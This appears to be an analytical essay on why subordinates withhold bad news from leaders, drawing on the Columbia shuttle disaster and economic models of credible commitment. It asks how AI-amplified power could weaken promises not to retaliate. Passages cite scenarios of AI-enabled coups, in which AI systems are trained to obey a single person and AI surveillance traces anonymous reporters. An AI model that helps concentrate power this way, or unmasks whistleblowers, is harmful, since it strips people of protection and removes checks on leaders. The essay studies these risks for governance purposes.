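# How Leaders with AI-Amplified Power Can Get Honest Information from Subordinates

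## How fear keeps bad news from leaders, and what AI changes

The heads of companies, governments and states learn most of what happens below them from employees, officials and contractors. Because leaders can dismiss these subordinates, stall their careers or do worse, subordinates have a reason to hold back bad news, meaning true but unwelcome information that a project or policy is failing or dangerous. Economists, political scientists and organisational researchers have studied this problem for decades. Artificial intelligence gives it a new form because leaders can use AI to do work, watch people and enforce orders, all of which once required the cooperation of many people. Power that grows in this way is AI-amplified power, and the practical question is whether a leader who holds it can credibly promise that nobody will suffer for reporting a danger.

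### An e-mail that Rodney Rocha did not send

An accident at NASA shows the problem in a mild form. On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the space shuttle Columbia during launch and hit the left wing. Engineers found the strike on film the next day. Rodney Rocha, a NASA structural engineer, co-chaired the team estimating the damage, and on 21 January he asked his managers to get pictures of the wing from outside agencies. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision-making during the flight*, shuttle managers called off a request to the military the next morning, within 90 minutes after it was made. They had looked for anyone with a formal "requirement" for the pictures and found nobody, but they had not asked Rocha's team.

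In a second message, *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia*, Rocha (2003) called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", warned of "potentially grave hazards" and reminded his readers of the safety posters on NASA's walls: "if it's not safe, say so". He printed the message and showed it to a colleague but did not send it. A handwritten note on the printout records that he also discussed it with his division's management. On 1 February, Columbia broke up on its way home, killing all seven crew members.

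Rocha told the investigators that he did not want to jump the chain of command and would defer to management's judgment. He did not say that he was afraid, but others on the team said they feared that peers and managers would single them out for ridicule if they persisted. Ridicule is a small penalty compared with dismissal or prison, but the fear of it was enough to keep them from pressing the point.

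It is also unclear whether sending the e-mail would have saved anyone. Eight years later, Rocha (2011) wrote in *Accident Case Study of Organizational Silence & Communication Breakdown* that nobody will probably ever know whether NASA could have prevented the loss. He had not been certain at the time either. On 26 January, after reviewing the contractors' calculations, he told his managers that he saw no threat to the flight. Like him, many people with bad news suspect a problem but don't know that there is one.

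### How warnings get lost

The simplest way for leaders to lose information is for subordinates to stay silent. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in fields such as consulting, finance and pharmaceuticals, and 34 recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. The reason they gave most often was fear of being seen as complainers or troublemakers and of damaging working relationships. The interviewees were volunteers from part-time business classes at one university, and a single occasion was enough to be counted, so the figure is weak evidence of how often employees withhold warnings. About a third of the interviewees had kept quiet about faults in how the organisation worked or performed, which is perhaps more telling, since leaders would most want to know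 about those. Some of this silence is unrelated to bosses, because people dislike giving bad news to anybody. Psychologists call this the "mum effect", and hierarchy seems to strengthen it.

A warning can also come too late, often because the person who could give it is waiting for proof. On 23 January a colleague in mission operations offered to take the request for pictures through her own channels. Rocha declined because he thought managers would not change their minds without definitive data. But the pictures were that data, so his team had to prove that the shuttle was in danger to get the evidence that would show whether it was. When subordinates suffer for raising false alarms, they will tend to wait until they are sure, and by then the accident may have happened.

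Softened wording is harder to catch because nobody has to lie. On 24 January the team briefed a manager, Don McCormack. They stressed that they did not know where the foam had hit and that their damage-prediction program, Crater, had never dealt with debris nearly this large. They thought the foam was 640 times larger than the pieces in its test data. An hour later McCormack summarised the findings aloud for the senior mission managers, without the team's charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but when the chair, Linda Ham, restated the result as a matter of repairs after landing, he agreed. The official minutes left out the foam strike. Milliken and colleagues cite several older studies in which subordinates trimmed the negative parts of what they reported to their superiors. The evidence is inconsistent, but trimming seems most likely among people who want promotion and distrust their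 supervisor.

A leader who hears nothing may grow suspicious, but false good news removes that suspicion. *The Dictator's Dilemma* (Wintrobe, 1998) retells the story of the emperor Nero, who was proudest of his lyre playing. Greek cities began sending him every prize they had for it, and he concluded that the Greeks alone "really listen to music". In a milder case at NASA, an engineer at another centre simulated shuttle landings with two flat tyres. He sent his worst results only to his own managers and a few selected engineers, but sent the favourable ones to a wider audience that included Rocha. The favourable results came from genuine simulations, but sharing them without the worst ones was misleading.

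Leaders also lose honest information when candid people leave or never join. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* lists withdrawal and staff turnover among the effects of feeling unable to speak. One man whom Milliken and colleagues interviewed stayed in his job but described himself as a "yes man" in "a detached mode" after a complaint got him labeled a troublemaker. A leader who hires for loyalty ends up without candid people sooner. This loss leaves the least evidence, because there is no unsent e-mail for an investigator to find.

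Leaders are also poor judges of how much pressure they exert. Before the Columbia accident, NASA was working towards a space-station launch on 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later asked whether the pressure to meet that date had been undue. Members of upper management said it definitely had not. The workforce described real pressure and growing worry about safety, and the board found that the evidence supported them.

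### The dictator's dilemma and the promise that would solve it

People are more likely to stay silent when the gap in power is wider. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, which NYU Stern summarises, Elizabeth Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that people's sense of having little power relative to others at work was a key factor in their silence. The economist Ronald Wintrobe had earlier made a similar argument about political rulers. The more a ruler threatens people, the more they fear saying anything that might displease him, and the less he knows about what they think. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, 2024) quotes Wintrobe's point that a ruler who gains power therefore also has "more reason" to be afraid, a problem known as the dictator's dilemma. The paper's example is Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, who appeared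 on a balcony in December 1989 before a crowd that party officials had assembled for him. Video shows his shock when the crowd jeered, and he was dead within four days.

Gehlbach and colleagues point out that fear does not automatically make a ruler less secure, because the police who frighten people into false praise can also put down a revolt, and formal models can weigh one effect against the other. But force can make up for the lost information only when the danger is political discontent, since a ruler can send troops into the streets without knowing who hates him. When the danger is technical, such as a damaged shuttle wing or a flawed AI model, fear hides the problem from the leader and does nothing to protect against it.

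A leader who promises that nobody will suffer for speaking up has to give subordinates a reason to believe it. NASA's posters invited candour, and Rocha quoted one in the message he didn't send. But the posters were not a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can believe because breaking it would be impossible or would do too much harm to the person who made it. Leaders could ignore the posters without consequence. Part of the difficulty is that a leader makes the promise on a calm day but decides whether to keep it when an embarrassing report arrives. The subordinate has to guess in advance what the leader will do then. Sincerity helps less than one might hope, because the subordinate cannot see it and the leader may later change their mind.

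Power makes this worse as well, because a leader who is free to do as they like is also free to break their word. In a dictatorship, the ruler, the loyalists and the public cannot readily trust one another's promises, according to a review of Wintrobe's book published by the Independent Institute, an American think tank. So as a leader gains power, subordinates take a greater risk when they bring bad news and find it harder to believe a promise that they will be safe.

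### What AI may change

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about the seizure of power, but its starting point also matters for the flow of information. Even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers to carry out their orders, and these people can refuse, stall or tell outsiders. Sufficiently capable AI systems could do the same work, and developers could train them to obey one person. In one of the report's scenarios, an AI company replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction, after management argues that further ethical limits would harm productivity. In another, a president fills the executive branch with systems that put presidential directives first.

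The report also argues that most people inside an AI company could lose access to its strongest models. Many researchers need those models for their work today, but once AI systems can do the research, the company may replace those researchers and leave only a few senior leaders with access. Executives could also demand unrestricted use for themselves while security rules shut out their staff.

Forethought was describing systems that outperform top human experts in fields such as strategy and cyber offence, well beyond the models of April 2025. Even with such systems, concentration of power is not certain. *Extreme power concentration*, published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, acknowledges that competition may keep strong models available to customers and that lagging developers may catch up. It also notes that leaders who rely on large workforces, such as the 130,000 people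 the Manhattan Project employed at its peak, need to convince people that the work is at least acceptable, a need that AI could remove.

This has two consequences for honest reporting, though neither source measures them. First, every person an AI system replaces is someone who could have reported bad news. Second, leaders keep many promises to their staff because they need them. A company that cannot run without its engineers will hesitate to punish one of them in front of the others, who might resign. If AI can do the work, retaliation (dismissal, demotion, a lawsuit or other harm in response to a report) becomes less risky for the company, and the promise not to retaliate grows weaker even if the leader is sincere. Partial automation is enough to have this effect, since a team of thirty that the company could cut to ten has already lost some of its leverage.

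Better surveillance probably makes anonymous reporting harder too. A leader can look for the author of an unsigned report by checking who knew the facts, who opened the files that week, and whose writing it resembles. Rocha's team had more than 30 members, but an unsigned note about the misuse of Crater would have pointed to the few who understood the program. Investigators used to need days of reading and interviews to narrow thirty names to three, and it often wasn't worth the effort. An AI system with access to e-mail and document logs could make such searches routine.

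Forethought expects cheap AI labour to expand surveillance, but it offers no case of a leader identifying a source this way. To catch leaders who misuse AI, it recommends that companies log how people use their systems and review the records. Such logs protect staff when an independent auditor controls them, but a leader who controls them can see who has been looking into a problem. Someone who wants to report a problem anonymously could have a model rewrite the note in neutral prose. That disguises the writer's style, but the leader can still narrow down the source if only three people knew about the problem.

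A lost warning does more harm when the leader is more powerful, because the leader's mistakes reach further. Each warning also matters more when power is concentrated, because fewer people are in a position to notice a danger. Suppose that everyone who sees a danger has a one-in-five chance of reporting it, independently of the rest. If thirty people see it, the chance that nobody reports it is about 0.1%. If only three do, the chance is 51%. Independence is a generous assumption, since a shared fear can silence all thirty at once; Rocha's team dropped, as a group, the idea of a slide asking again for pictures. High stakes may also embolden people to speak and give leaders more reason to listen. I expect that to help most when the danger is plain, and least when a subordinate has only a suspicion and would suffer for being wrong.

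AI may also bring leaders information that no subordinate would. Ham tried to find out who wanted pictures of the wing, but the managers she asked gave her no useful answer. The answer was in an engineer's e-mail from the previous afternoon. A system that read the mission's records could have found it, and could have shown her the engineers' charts directly, without anyone softening them. 80,000 Hours lists greater transparency among the possible benefits of AI, and Forethought proposes systems that alert independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup. Whether an AI system gives its owner an honest account is a separate question. Rocha felt free to type out his doubts, but people who know that a machine reads their mail will write less in it.

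### Three kinds of leader

The head of an AI company leads a fairly small, skilled staff who can, for now, take their knowledge to a rival, and the company is subject to courts and regulators. The particular problem at these companies is secrecy, because they use their strongest models internally for months before releasing them. Few outsiders can therefore check a reassuring report, and automating research threatens the jobs of the insiders who could.

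Governments have more layers, so delays and softened wording can do more harm, as at NASA. In a democracy, courts, the legislature and elections can hold a leader to a promise. But ministers change, and an official can't be sure the next one will keep the last one's promises. Forethought adds that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use. AI could do that work, which would let a vindictive leader use those powers selectively against critics.

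A single ruler who relies on AI has no superior who can enforce the ruler's promises. Single rulers have shown restraint because they depend on generals and officials and cannot risk frightening them too much. AI may end that dependence, and the ruler would then rely for news on the AI systems that replaced these people. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, AI company executives sit on a council that directs American AI development, and their systems determine what information reaches the other members. A ruler who cannot inspect how the replacement systems work would be in the same position as those members.

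## Why rational subordinates hide bad news

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of why subordinates hide bad news. Most are versions of the principal-agent problem, in which a leader depends on the effort or knowledge of a subordinate who wants something different. Subordinates in these models compare what they would gain and lose by speaking, and they often do better by keeping quiet, even though they are not timid or disloyal by nature.

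### What one report costs and gains

In this example with invented numbers, an engineer has found a fault and thinks there is a 30% chance that his leader will punish him for reporting it. Punishment would be a loss of 10 to him, so his expected loss from reporting is 0.3 × 10 = 3. Reporting has a 40% chance of leading to a fix, which is worth 5 to him, and it spares him a 20% chance of being blamed later, which would be a loss of 4. His expected gain is (0.4 × 5) + (0.2 × 4) = 2.8, which is less than 3, so he stays silent. If the chance of punishment were 25%, his expected loss would be 2.5 and he would report the fault.

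The engineer breaks even when the chance of punishment is 28%, and the real chance could easily be higher without the leader knowing. The fix may be worth thousands of times more to the company or the public than to the engineer, but only his own share enters his decision. If he is only half sure that the fault is real, the gain drops to 1.4 while the penalty stays the same, so he speaks only if the chance of punishment is below 14%. Rocha's team was in roughly this position, with a suspicion and no proof.

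### What layers do to a warning

Most warnings have to pass through other managers to reach the leader. Suppose five managers stand between an engineer and the leader, and each independently passes on 80% of the bad news they receive. Only about 33% of warnings (0.8⁵) would reach the leader, even though each manager is fairly honest. For 80% to get through, each manager would have to pass on about 96%.

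Silence should therefore reassure a leader only slightly. Suppose one project in five has a fault and nobody raises false alarms. Of 1,000 projects, 200 have a fault, and the five managers lose the warning in about 134 of those cases. The leader also hears no warning about the 800 sound projects, so 134 of the 934 projects with no warning are faulty. Silence therefore lowers the chance of a fault only from 20% to about 14%. With a single manager in between, the chance would fall to about 5%, so a leader who forgets the other four will think the risk is a third of what it is.

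The layers also give the engineer less reason to speak. If the 40% chance of a fix applies only when the leader hears the warning, a warning from the engineer has about a 13% chance of leading to a fix. His gain from speaking then falls to about 1.5, and he speaks only if the chance of punishment is below 15%.

Silence from a subordinate the leader already trusts may be even less informative. *A Dynamic Model of Censorship* (Sun 2019) studies an agent who can hide bad news, at some loss to themselves, from an evaluator judging their ability. The agent hides it when this would keep them in the job for enough extra time to justify the loss. If one piece of bad news would settle the question of ability, agents with a high reputation always hide it, while those whose reputation is below a certain threshold hide it only sometimes or not at all. Hiding bad news hurts good agents as well as the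 evaluator, presumably because a clean record no longer proves much.

### Agreeing with the boss

The engineer in the illustration feared punishment, but subordinates can have reason to distort their reports even when nobody threatens them. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, Prendergast (1993) showed that ordinary performance pay is enough to give them such a reason.

A boss wants to estimate some quantity, such as how long a project will be delayed. A worker can investigate it, and the harder he works, the more accurate his estimate. The boss can't see how hard he works, but she has a rougher estimate of her own. If nobody will ever learn the true value, she can reward him only for how close his answer comes to hers, as Overcoming Bias explains in *Why Yes Men*. A worker with no idea of her opinion would do best to report what he found, because both estimates tend to fall near the truth. But workers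 usually have some idea. If his tests point to a delay of twelve months and he gathers that she expects eight, he earns more by reporting ten. She then takes his answer as independent support for her view, even though he based it partly on what he thought she expected.

Strong incentives therefore increase effort but reduce honesty. Prendergast concludes that firms may do best to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, and that the pressure to conform is likely to make decisions more centralised. Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, add that a firm that monitors its supervisors' decisions directly also risks turning those supervisors into yes men. Firms may therefore prefer bureaucratic rules and flatter pay, even though both are inefficient in individual cases.

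The economists Ewerhart and Schmitz dispute how general this conflict between effort and honesty is. *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* shows that an optimally designed contract can make the worker both investigate properly and report truthfully, so the conflict arises only under certain pay schemes. The objection is fair, but such contracts would probably help few offices, where bosses tend to judge reports by whether they sound right.

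### Paying for an early warning

In Prendergast's model the truth is never revealed, but Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, model projects that eventually succeed or fail publicly. The leader first announces how pay will depend on results. The subordinate then works hard or slacks, which the leader can't observe, and privately learns how likely the project is to succeed. He reports this likelihood, truthfully or not, and the leader decides whether to cancel. If the project goes ahead, its outcome determines the subordinate's pay.

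If the leader does nothing that affects the project, she doesn't have to pay extra for honest warnings. The subordinate's pay depends only on the project's outcome, so he loses nothing by warning her that it may fail. She can still use the warning elsewhere, for example by licensing another firm's technology in case her own team fails.

When the leader cancels a project, nobody learns how it would have ended, so she loses her only evidence of how hard the subordinate worked. The subordinate loses his chance of a success bonus, so he will admit to poor prospects only if she pays him for it. The best contract therefore has three levels of pay: the most for success, a middle amount for a warning that leads to cancellation, and the least for a project that fails after the subordinate vouched for it. The middle amount has to match what he gives up. If the leader cancels every project with less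 than a 30% chance of success, the bonus for a warning is 30% of the bonus for success.

But the leader also pays the warning bonus to people whose projects are failing because they slacked. To keep hard work worthwhile, she has to raise the success bonus too, which increases the wage bill. Levitt and Snyder conclude that, if she can commit in advance, she should let some projects continue even though she expects them to lose money, because the extra effort this encourages is worth more than the losses. She could commit to this by letting the subordinate decide when to cancel, moving the team off site, or being too busy to interfere.

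A safety warning is nearly always the expensive kind, because its purpose is to make the leader intervene. An engineer who persuades a company to hold back a dangerous AI model can't show afterwards that it would have done harm, and colleagues may remember only the delay. The scheme also assumes that the leader will pay the warning bonus. An enforceable contract guarantees this in the theoretical model, but an informal assurance would not.

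### Loyal advisers and able ones

Leaders also choose their advisers, a choice Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin model in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes the paper as the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. An adviser who can tell when a ruler is about to fall can also tell when it is safe to betray that ruler, so weak rulers have a reason to appoint mediocre advisers.

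The same two economists developed the idea further in a newer model, which shows the adviser's reasoning in detail. In Egorov and Sonin (2026), *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, a ruler is vulnerable with probability *q*. A costly precaution would save a vulnerable ruler, and without it the ruler falls. The adviser reads the situation correctly with probability *θ*, which measures competence and runs from one half (a coin toss) to one. An honest adviser earns a wage *w*. One who hides a danger suffers a punishment *π* if the ruler survives, but collects a reward *R* from the opposition if the ruler falls. An adviser who sees signs of danger will therefore lie when

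*R* > *w* + (*w* + *π*) × (1 − *q*)(1 − *θ*) / (*qθ*).

The last term shrinks as competence rises, because a better adviser runs less risk of betraying a ruler who then survives. For example, if *q* is one half, the wage is 1 and the punishment is 9, an adviser who is right 60% of the time lies only for a reward above about 7.7. One who is right 90% of the time lies for any reward above about 2.1, and one who is never wrong lies for any reward above the wage.

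A ruler can fall because an able adviser lied or because a less able one missed the danger. Rulers who would lose more by falling put more weight on loyalty and appoint less able advisers. Repression raises those stakes. A ruler who has executed opponents faces fewer challengers for a while, but can expect to be executed if defeated. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble", in which a perfectly rational ruler is surrounded by people who do not know enough to give a warning. Such a ruler can make terrible decisions even when no adviser is considering treason.

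This theory fits a company less well than a ruler's court, since most engineers gain nothing if their chief executive loses power. A milder version may still apply, because a leader who fears leaks or defections to a rival has a reason to keep the best-informed staff away from sensitive decisions, and those staff are the most likely to notice a danger.

Lies can also build up over time. In *The Dictator's Dilemma*, Putkaradze (2024) models a ruler who steers a country towards a target using only advisers' reports. An adviser who suddenly became honest would make things look abruptly worse and have to explain why, so Putkaradze assumes that the deception never shrinks. The ruler keeps good control for a few months to a year, but then the country slowly drifts off course while the ruler believes the government is doing reasonably well. Much of this result follows directly from the assumption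 that deception never shrinks. When Putkaradze lets an adviser correct small lies while ordinary fluctuations hide the corrections, the system becomes more stable. This suggests that subordinates need a way to correct old reports without ruining themselves.

### When a ruler escapes the dilemma

In all these models the leader is worse off for being misled. Gehlbach and colleagues ask whether that holds for a ruler who can compensate with force. In their model, neither the ruler nor the opposition knows whether the ruler is popular, but both see whether the public appears to support the ruler. A popular ruler always appears to have support. An unpopular one sometimes does too, and repression makes this more likely. The ruler then decides whether to mobilise the security forces, which guarantees survival but at some loss to the ruler. The opposition then decides whether to challenge the ruler,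 and succeeds only if the ruler is unpopular and has not mobilised.

Suppose, for illustration, that the ruler has a 40% chance of being popular, and that the opposition gives up 20% of what power is worth whenever it mounts a challenge. The opposition will therefore not challenge the ruler if it is at least 80% sure that he or she is popular. Now suppose the crowds cheer.

| Chance that an unpopular ruler is cheered anyway | Chance that a cheered ruler is popular | What follows |
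|---|---|---|
| 10% (little repression) | 87% | The opposition stays at home and the ruler need not mobilise |
| 50% (moderate) | 57% | The opposition challenges; the ruler gambles if mobilising is expensive |
| 90% (severe) | 43% | The ruler mobilises, provided that it is cheap enough |

A mildly repressive ruler therefore has no dilemma, because people still mean what they say. A severely repressive ruler is badly informed but usually has the means to mobilise every time. Rulers in between may gamble, and some lose, as Ceaușescu did.

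An election that the ruler could lose partly solves the dilemma. In the middle row of the table, the ruler does best with an election that always reports a win for a popular ruler and fakes a win for an unpopular one a third of the time. A reported win then makes the opposition exactly 80% sure that the ruler is popular, so it stays at home, and the ruler's chance of surviving without mobilising rises from 57% to 71%. An election that the ruler always won would persuade nobody. Gehlbach and colleagues found, in an early version of the argument presented in 2022, that the dilemma disappears entirely if the ruler can adjust punishments finely enough to produce any chosen amount of self-censorship.

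Real rulers have never had such fine control, though AI surveillance might bring them closer to it. If AI also made it easy to mobilise, this model implies that rulers would mobilise more often and gamble less often on their popularity.

### Where the models disagree

The models have conflicting implications for punishment because their leaders punish different things. In Egorov and Sonin's model, harsher penalties keep advisers honest because the ruler punishes only proven lies. Lies can be proven because whoever wins the power struggle learns afterwards what the adviser really knew. In the model by Gehlbach and colleagues, citizens suffer for saying something unwelcome, true or not, so more repression makes their statements of support less believable. Most leaders can't find out afterwards what an adviser really knew, so a rule against misleading the leader can easily turn into a rule against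 being wrong. Such a rule gives the engineer who is only half sure another reason to stay silent.

The two models also differ on rewards. In Prendergast's model, stronger performance pay makes reports less truthful. Levitt and Snyder's leader can get both effort and truth by paying more, because outcomes eventually show who was right. Their approach suits a factory line or a sales forecast better than a rare catastrophe. If a system has a 2% chance of failing badly, it will probably work, and whoever gave the warning will look mistaken. Leaders who judge safety reports are therefore often closer to Prendergast's boss, who can check reports only against their own opinion.

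None of this is strong evidence about how people behave. Levitt and Snyder say they lacked the systematic data to test their predictions directly, and Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that game theory gives most of the people involved no choices to make. The models are most useful for showing which facts matter, such as whether the truth comes out later and who gains if the leader fails.

### When a leader may prefer not to know

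Sometimes a leader is better off without information. Economists call it rational ignorance to forgo information whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits. In Levitt and Snyder's model, many of the drawbacks come from what the leader will do once she knows. If she can't commit to leaving weak projects alone, she will cancel every project she expects will lose money. Because the subordinate knows this in advance, he has so much less reason to work hard that she may prefer not to ask for warnings.

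A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how. A project gains 100 if it succeeds and loses 100 if it fails. Promising projects always succeed, doubtful ones succeed 40% of the time, and hopeless ones never do. Hard work costs the subordinate 20 and gives him a 70% chance of a promising project, 20% of a doubtful one and 10% of a hopeless one. If he slacks, the chances are 20%, 20% and 60%. The leader pays the smallest bonuses that make hard work worthwhile.

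| What the leader does | Average return | Average pay | Left for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks nothing and runs every project | 56 | 31 | 25 |
| Cancels only hopeless projects | 66 | 31 | 35 |
| Learns everything and cancels doubtful projects too | 70 | 55 | 15 |

A doubtful project loses 20 on average, so a leader who knows about one will want to cancel it. But a subordinate with a doubtful project will admit it only if paid 40% of the success bonus, and anyone with a hopeless project can claim the same payment. To keep hard work worthwhile, the leader then has to raise the success bonus from 40 to about 67. She would do better to ask nothing, or even to pay no bonuses and accept slack work, which would leave her with 20. She does best by asking only whether the project is hopeless, because she then never learns which projects are doubtful and isn't tempted to cancel them.

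Giving a boss more information can also reduce workers' effort when the penalty for slacking starts at a sharp limit. Workers under precise surveillance can go right up to the limit, while those who don't know exactly what the boss can see have to stay well clear of it. *More monitoring can induce less effort* (Cowen and Glazer, 1996) suggests that an organisation may therefore deliberately leave monitoring to someone poorly informed. AI monitoring could reduce effort in this way. It could also tempt leaders to stop rewarding candour, since Levitt and Snyder expect organisations to monitor people instead of rewarding warnings wherever monitoring is cheap and easy. Monitoring works for a bank teller's cash drawer, but it can't detect a doubt that an engineer has never written down.

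Leaders may also avoid bad news because it is unpleasant. *Groupthink* (Bénabou, 2013) models people who feel pleasure or dread when they think about the future and who can choose to ignore warning signs. Denial spreads when one person's denial makes things worse for the others, because the truth then becomes more painful to face. In a hierarchy, subordinates therefore tend to pick up realism or delusion from their leaders.

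Levitt and Snyder's leader at least bears the whole loss when a project fails, so if she chooses to stay ignorant, she risks only her own money. The head of a company whose product endangers the public bears only part of the loss. Suppose a failure in the table costs 100 in total, of which outsiders bear 80. A doubtful project now gains the leader 28 on average, while everyone together still loses 20. Since she has no reason to cancel the project, she has no reason to pay anyone to tell her that it is doubtful.

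## What makes a promise not to punish believable

A leader who wants honest reports gains by promising not to punish people for them, but may gain by breaking the promise once an embarrassing report arrives. Suppose an engineer tells the head of an AI company that a model due out next week is dangerous. The head will still have the warning after firing the engineer, and the firing could save the launch and discourage colleagues from raising the same objection. Economists call this problem time inconsistency, because the plan that was best at the start is no longer the best choice later.

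To be believed, the leader therefore has to give up some freedom to retaliate. In a bargain, people who cannot back down are easier to believe. Thomas Schelling, the economist who developed the theory of commitment, recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he put this idea as "weakness is often strength". A leader can become weaker in this sense by staking their reputation on the promise, letting others enforce it, not finding out who reported, or handing the power to punish to someone else.

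### A reputation worth keeping

Suppose that punishing a reporter brings the leader a one-time gain *g*, and that honest reports are worth *v* to the leader in every period, say every quarter. If the leader ever punishes a reporter, nobody reports again. The leader gives each quarter only a fraction *δ* of the weight of the one before, partly out of impatience and partly because the leader may have lost the job by then. The lost reports are then worth *δv* + *δ*²*v* + *δ*³*v* and so on, which adds up to *δv*/(1 − *δ*). The promise is believable if

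*g* ≤ *δv* / (1 − *δ*).

With *δ* at 0.9, future reports are worth nine times *v*. If the gain from punishing is 5, the promise holds when reports are worth 1 per quarter, because the leader would give up 9 to gain 5. It fails when they are worth 0.5, because the leader would give up only 4.5. The table shows the same promise under other assumptions.

| Situation | *v* | *δ* | Value of future reports | Does the promise hold if *g* = 5? |
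|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.9 | 9 | Yes |
| AI supplies half of what staff used to report | 0.5 | 0.9 | 4.5 | No |
| The leader is more likely to leave soon | 1 | 0.8 | 4 | No |
| Each quarter has a 10% chance of a decisive moment, after which reports are worthless | 1 | 0.81 | 4.3 | No |
| The same, but AI doubles what each warning is worth | 2 | 0.81 | 8.5 | Yes |

Only what human reports add to the leader's other sources counts toward *v*. If AI systems that read logs and run tests find half the problems that staff would have reported, or the leader merely believes they do, the promise can fail without any change in the leader's character. But AI may also make each remaining warning more valuable by raising the stakes, so the overall effect could go either way.

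A leader's promise not to punish is harder to believe if the leader expects a decisive moment after which honest reports won't matter. The head of an AI company might expect this if they believe that the first firm to build a certain system will win permanently. If everyone knew the date, the leader would lose nothing by punishing the last person to report before it, so nobody would make that report. The leader would then lose nothing by punishing the second-to-last reporter, and the same reasoning would rule out every earlier report. An uncertain date weakens the promise less, as the table shows. But the leader probably also gains most from silencing someone just before the decisive moment, so the promise is weakest for the report that matters most.

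Even the starting point in the table is generous, because it assumes that staff never forgive. If they started reporting again after five quarters, the leader would lose only about 3.7 and would punish. The loss also depends on staff recognising the punishment, and a leader who holds up a promotion for a year can blame performance. At the Countess of Chester Hospital in England, consultants raised the alarm about a high death rate among newborn babies. Executives sent them into mediation with the nurse they had reported and made them apologise to her in writing (Ercole, 2026, *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure*). If colleagues have only an even chance of recognising such treatment as retaliation, the expected loss in the first row falls from 9 to 4.5.

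Ercole's own model is about hospital managers who decide whether to investigate or dismiss a report, but their tenure has the same effect as *δ*. Managers who expect to leave soon put little weight on later harm to patients or on later exposure. At the extreme, they dismiss every report. Their successors inherit files marked "unsubstantiated" without the reasoning behind them, and each file gives them less reason to believe the next person who reports.

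Dictators must know their subjects' changing needs to stay in power, as Egorov and Sonin (2024) point out, yet they tend to be badly informed. In the condition above, *v* is large for such rulers, but they may gain even more from crushing a possible rival.

### Supporters who can act together

A leader who punishes one person for an honest report loses little if nobody else finds out. Suppose the reports worth 1 per quarter come from ten engineers, each contributing 0.1. If the leader punishes one engineer and only that engineer stops reporting, the leader gives up future reports worth 0.9 to gain 5. If all ten stop, the leader gives up 9. The promise is believable only if at least six of the ten would find out and stop reporting.

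Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, shows how much this difference matters. In the model, a ruler enjoys the income of an island until a challenger defeats him in battle. To win, he needs captains, who will fight only if they expect a share of the income afterwards. After the victory he is tempted not to pay them. The model compares rulers by what happens when they cheat a captain:

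- Under an absolute ruler, only the cheated captain withdraws support, because the captains do not communicate with one another.
- With a "weak court", every captain hears of it and none will fight for the ruler again, but he keeps the island's income until the next challenger arrives.
- With a "strong court", the captains can bring him down at once.

In Myerson's worked example, the island yields 90 a year (taking a year as the unit of time) and a challenger arrives every five years on average. Rulers with strong courts end up with 30 captains each, who receive 2.5 a year apiece, or 75 in total. A ruler with a weak court could never recruit captains against such rivals, because they would expect him to betray them. If he betrayed them all, he could keep the full 90 until the next challenge, which is worth 360 to him, whereas keeping his word is worth at most about 109. With a strong court,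 a ruler who betrays his captains falls immediately, so betrayal is worth nothing to him and his promise is believable. A leader competing for power is therefore better off with supporters who can remove him.

The model concerns promised rewards, but the same logic applies to promises not to punish messengers. Engineers who would resign together if the company fired one of them for a safety report are a kind of court. Dragu and Polborn (2021) describe a related check on governments. Officials who could face penalties after a ruler falls carry out illegal orders half-heartedly, so the ruler may do better with a legal policy that they will implement properly. But each official's choice depends on what the others will do, so they may all obey if each expects the others to.

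The court also protects only people whom its members regard as their own. Myerson notes that a ruler can cheat outsiders without losing his courtiers' trust, so a contractor or a junior employee whom the senior researchers barely know may not be protected. Leaders can widen the protection somewhat by proclaiming a rule so often that breaking it would shock their supporters as much as a betrayal of one of them. A vague assurance in a staff handbook is unlikely to have that effect.

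Colleagues may also have their own reasons not to support a reporter. In Ercole's model, they can support a report, stay out of it or build a case against the person who made it. Supporting it means giving evidence, which exposes their own conduct to scrutiny, so they support only reports of sufficiently grave dangers. How grave depends heavily on how much support management wants before it acts. The advantage of staying out of a report that fails carries four times as much weight in their decision if management wants 80% of them to support it as it does if management wants half. Protecting the reporter's job can therefore produce more reports without management accepting any more of them. Ercole proposes an amnesty for colleagues who testify, modelled on leniency for price-fixing cartel members who confess. Pilots can receive a comparable immunity for promptly reporting unintended errors.

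AI could weaken a court in several ways. Myerson's result depends on the ruler facing challenges that require people's voluntary effort, and the force that a weak court can sustain shrinks as such challenges become rare. Myerson observes that a leader who could always recruit new supporters freely would have no reason to pay the old ones. AI systems that can replace a striking team would put a leader close to that position. In Myerson's account, tyrants such as Stalin abused even their own courtiers by sowing suspicion among them so that they could not coordinate. AI surveillance of staff messages might prevent coordination with less effort, since ten people who want to resign together first have to discuss it.

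### Records that do not prove who complained

Leaders cannot single out a reporter they cannot identify, but removing names from reports is often not enough, because the response to a report can reveal its source. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel model a leader who wants to catch a misbehaving subordinate and an informant who knows the truth. The subordinate threatens to retaliate against the informant if the leader intervenes. If the leader reacts too readily to reports, every intervention signals that the informant talked, and the threat keeps the informant silent. Some deliberate randomness in the leader's response makes that signal less clear.

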